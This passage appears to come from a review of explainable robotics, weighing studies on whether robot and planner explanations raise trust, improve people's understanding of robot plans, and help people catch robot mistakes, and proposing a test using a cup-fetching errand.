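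These scores measure whether the program selected the right facts, and nobody tested whether listeners understood the robot. The expected answers came partly from manual input and partly from automatic selection. The facts can also be false, because the system made mistakes in about 15 per cent of its judgements of spatial relations. For example, the robot could give the right kind of reason, such as "the orange block was below the blue block", when the orange block was somewhere else.

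The learned rules also sometimes contained irrelevant conditions. The researchers measured the rules' precision at 96 per cent, or 69 per cent when they counted these conditions as errors. A robot that cited such a rule might give a true reason along with an irrelevant one.

*Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* (Sridharan, 2023) describes a later version that plans at two levels of detail, for example rooms and the small areas within them. This version can explain itself at either level, and it asks the person to clarify an ambiguous question.

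### Do explanations make people trust a robot?

Most studies of robot explanations with real users measure trust. An early and influential one is *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019), in which a robot learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot learned a grammar of possible sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, from 64 human demonstrations, and a separate network predicted the next action from the forces on its gripper. The grammar and the network together opened significantly more bottles than either did alone.

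The researchers divided 150 people evenly into five groups. Everyone watched videos of the robot opening a bottle once and failing to open one once. One group saw only the videos. The other groups also saw a live display of the symbolic plan, a live display of the gripper forces, both displays, or a written summary at the end. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle.

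| Compared with video only | Trust rating | Predicting the robot's next action |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic plan | Higher (p = 0.027) | Better (p = 0.004) |
| Gripper forces | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both displays | Higher (p = 0.019) | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Written summary | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.036) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect. With five groups there are ten pairs to compare on each measure, so the trust results are only moderately strong. The higher trust is also hard to call an improvement, because all the groups watched the same success and the same failure. The display raised people's confidence without any evidence that the robot was more capable.

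Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, compared the classical planner Fast Downward with GPT-4o on puzzles in which a robot moves balls between rooms. Thirty people used four systems in random order, with two puzzles each. Fast Downward's plans were all correct. The researchers arranged for half of GPT-4o's plans to be wrong, so the study does not measure how well language models plan.

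Before learning whether each plan was right, participants rated their trust in the classical planner at 5.68 out of 7 on average, and their trust in the language model at 3.97. Adding an explanation to the language model's plans made no significant difference to trust. The classical planner, which gave no explanations, was the most trusted system in the study. Another version let people choose where the language model should start rewriting its plan. Trust rose slightly after the rewriting, but the increase could be due to chance, and the same model produced the new plan with no guarantee that it was better.

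Winikoff's 2026 study is the most direct test of whether robots should explain their actions at all. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group got a full explanation of each action, another got a contrastive explanation, and a third got none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers.

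People who got contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than people who got full explanations did, by half a point on a five-point scale. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who got the full explanation were significantly less likely than people who got none to believe that the machine had done the right thing. The machines acted sensibly in all six situations, so the full explanation made people's judgments less accurate in those two.

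The wording of the full explanations may be partly responsible. The full explanation for flipping a pancake was that the first side was ready, the robot wanted to cook pancakes, it wanted to make pancakes, and it had a spatula. In two drone situations, the full explanation cited a task to guide a rescue worker, although the drone was delivering supplies. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may lower trust.

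A contrastive explanation can be unhelpful when the program assumes a different alternative from the one people have in mind. For the pancake, the program assumed that the alternative was tossing it, so the short explanation was only "I did this because I have a spatula". Participants preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. A robot avoids this problem if it lets people state the alternative, as the resident did with the dishwasher.

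The timing of an explanation may also affect trust. LeMasurier et al. (2024) found that people trusted a robot that predicted problems and explained them in advance more than one that explained them after they had occurred. For the cup errand, this suggests that the robot should check for the child lock before setting off and tell the resident about it then.

Questionnaires may be a poor way to measure how explanations affect trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people supervise a robot while doing a second task, and used their behaviour to measure trust. The effect of an explanation faded after people had watched the robot several times, but their survey answers did not reflect these changes in trust. Chen and colleagues and Winikoff collected their trust ratings through questionnaires after brief exposure, so the ratings may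 miss such changes and are probably a weak guide to how much someone would trust a robot after living with it for a year.

### Do people understand the robot better?

For premise 4, understanding matters more than trust. Edmonds and colleagues tested understanding by showing people a new video of the robot without any explanations and asking them to predict its next action from eight possibilities. People who had earlier seen the symbolic plan did better than those who had seen only videos, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The written summary also improved prediction, although it did not raise trust.

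This is the best evidence here that symbolic displays help people understand a robot. The display showed which actions the robot was planning, but participants could not ask why it chose them. Someone can learn that pushing usually comes before twisting without learning that the cap has a lock. In the kitchen, a person could predict that the robot will open the cupboard before taking a cup, but still not know what it would do if the cup were on the counter.

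*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) reports a study of how much of a plan people need to hear. Participants saw 12 illustrated scenarios involving a warehouse robot. They weren't told the robot's goal, and they received its plan one action at a time. When the robot gave the most informative actions first, participants' average hit ratio was 0.85 after 20 per cent of the plan, or about two actions. When the actions came in a fixed order, participants needed half the plan to do as well with one order and almost all of it with the other. Similarly, a robot that first says it will put a cup on the table might not need to mention the door.

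Asking people whether they understand is a weaker test than checking whether they can answer questions about the robot correctly. In Winikoff's study, people reported understanding more with contrastive explanations than with full ones in only one of the six situations. In LeMasurier's, people rated the advance explanations as more understandable.

### Can people catch a robot's mistake?

A stronger reason for wanting an inspectable robot is that people could find its mistakes. Testing this would require people to judge plans or actions that are sometimes wrong, which Winikoff's study did not do. Edmonds and colleagues showed people a failed attempt, but asked them to predict actions, not to identify what had gone wrong.

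Chen and colleagues come closer, because their participants had to accept correct plans and reject wrong ones, with a bonus for accuracy.

| System | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | When people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planner, all plans correct | 1.76 | Before learning whether the plan was right |
| Language model | 1.52 | Before learning whether the plan was right |
| Language model with explanation | 1.76 | After the explanation |
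| Language model with a rewritten plan | 1.38 | After the rewriting |

The explanations improved people's judgements significantly compared with the plain language model. But each explanation included the verdict, for example that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved a certain ball to its room, and people were still wrong about one time in eight. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, knowing the correct result. A robot that mistakes a closed cupboard for an open one cannot supply such a verdict, because its records show no error.

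*Mirror Eyes* (2025) uses a better task for this purpose. Participants told a robot to put an object on a plate and had to say "stop" if they noticed a mistake. The researchers caused mistakes by making the language model misinterpret certain labels, so the robot sometimes reached for the wrong object or moved towards the wrong plate. The experiment compared configurations of the robot's head, which give people a different kind of cue from a list of facts and rules.

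Researchers also rarely check whether explanations that people like are faithful. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot et al., 2025) examined eight studies of how people and robots interpret each other's beliefs and intentions. All eight tested people's reactions, but none checked whether what people were told or shown matched the robot's internal reasoning. These studies do not focus on symbolic planners, for which faithfulness is easier to establish.

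None of these experiments planted a mistake in a robot's facts, rules or plan and measured whether people who were given all three found it. The cup errand could provide a simple test. One group would watch only a video of the gripper hitting the cupboard door, and another would also get the log. In some trials, the log would contain the false fact open(cupboard), and in others the rule for take would lack the precondition that the cupboard must be open. Both groups would have to identify what to correct.

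People with the log would probably find the false fact quickly, because it contradicts the video, but the missing precondition would be a harder test. The results could also differ sharply between engineers and residents, so an experiment with only one group would settle premise 4 only for that group.
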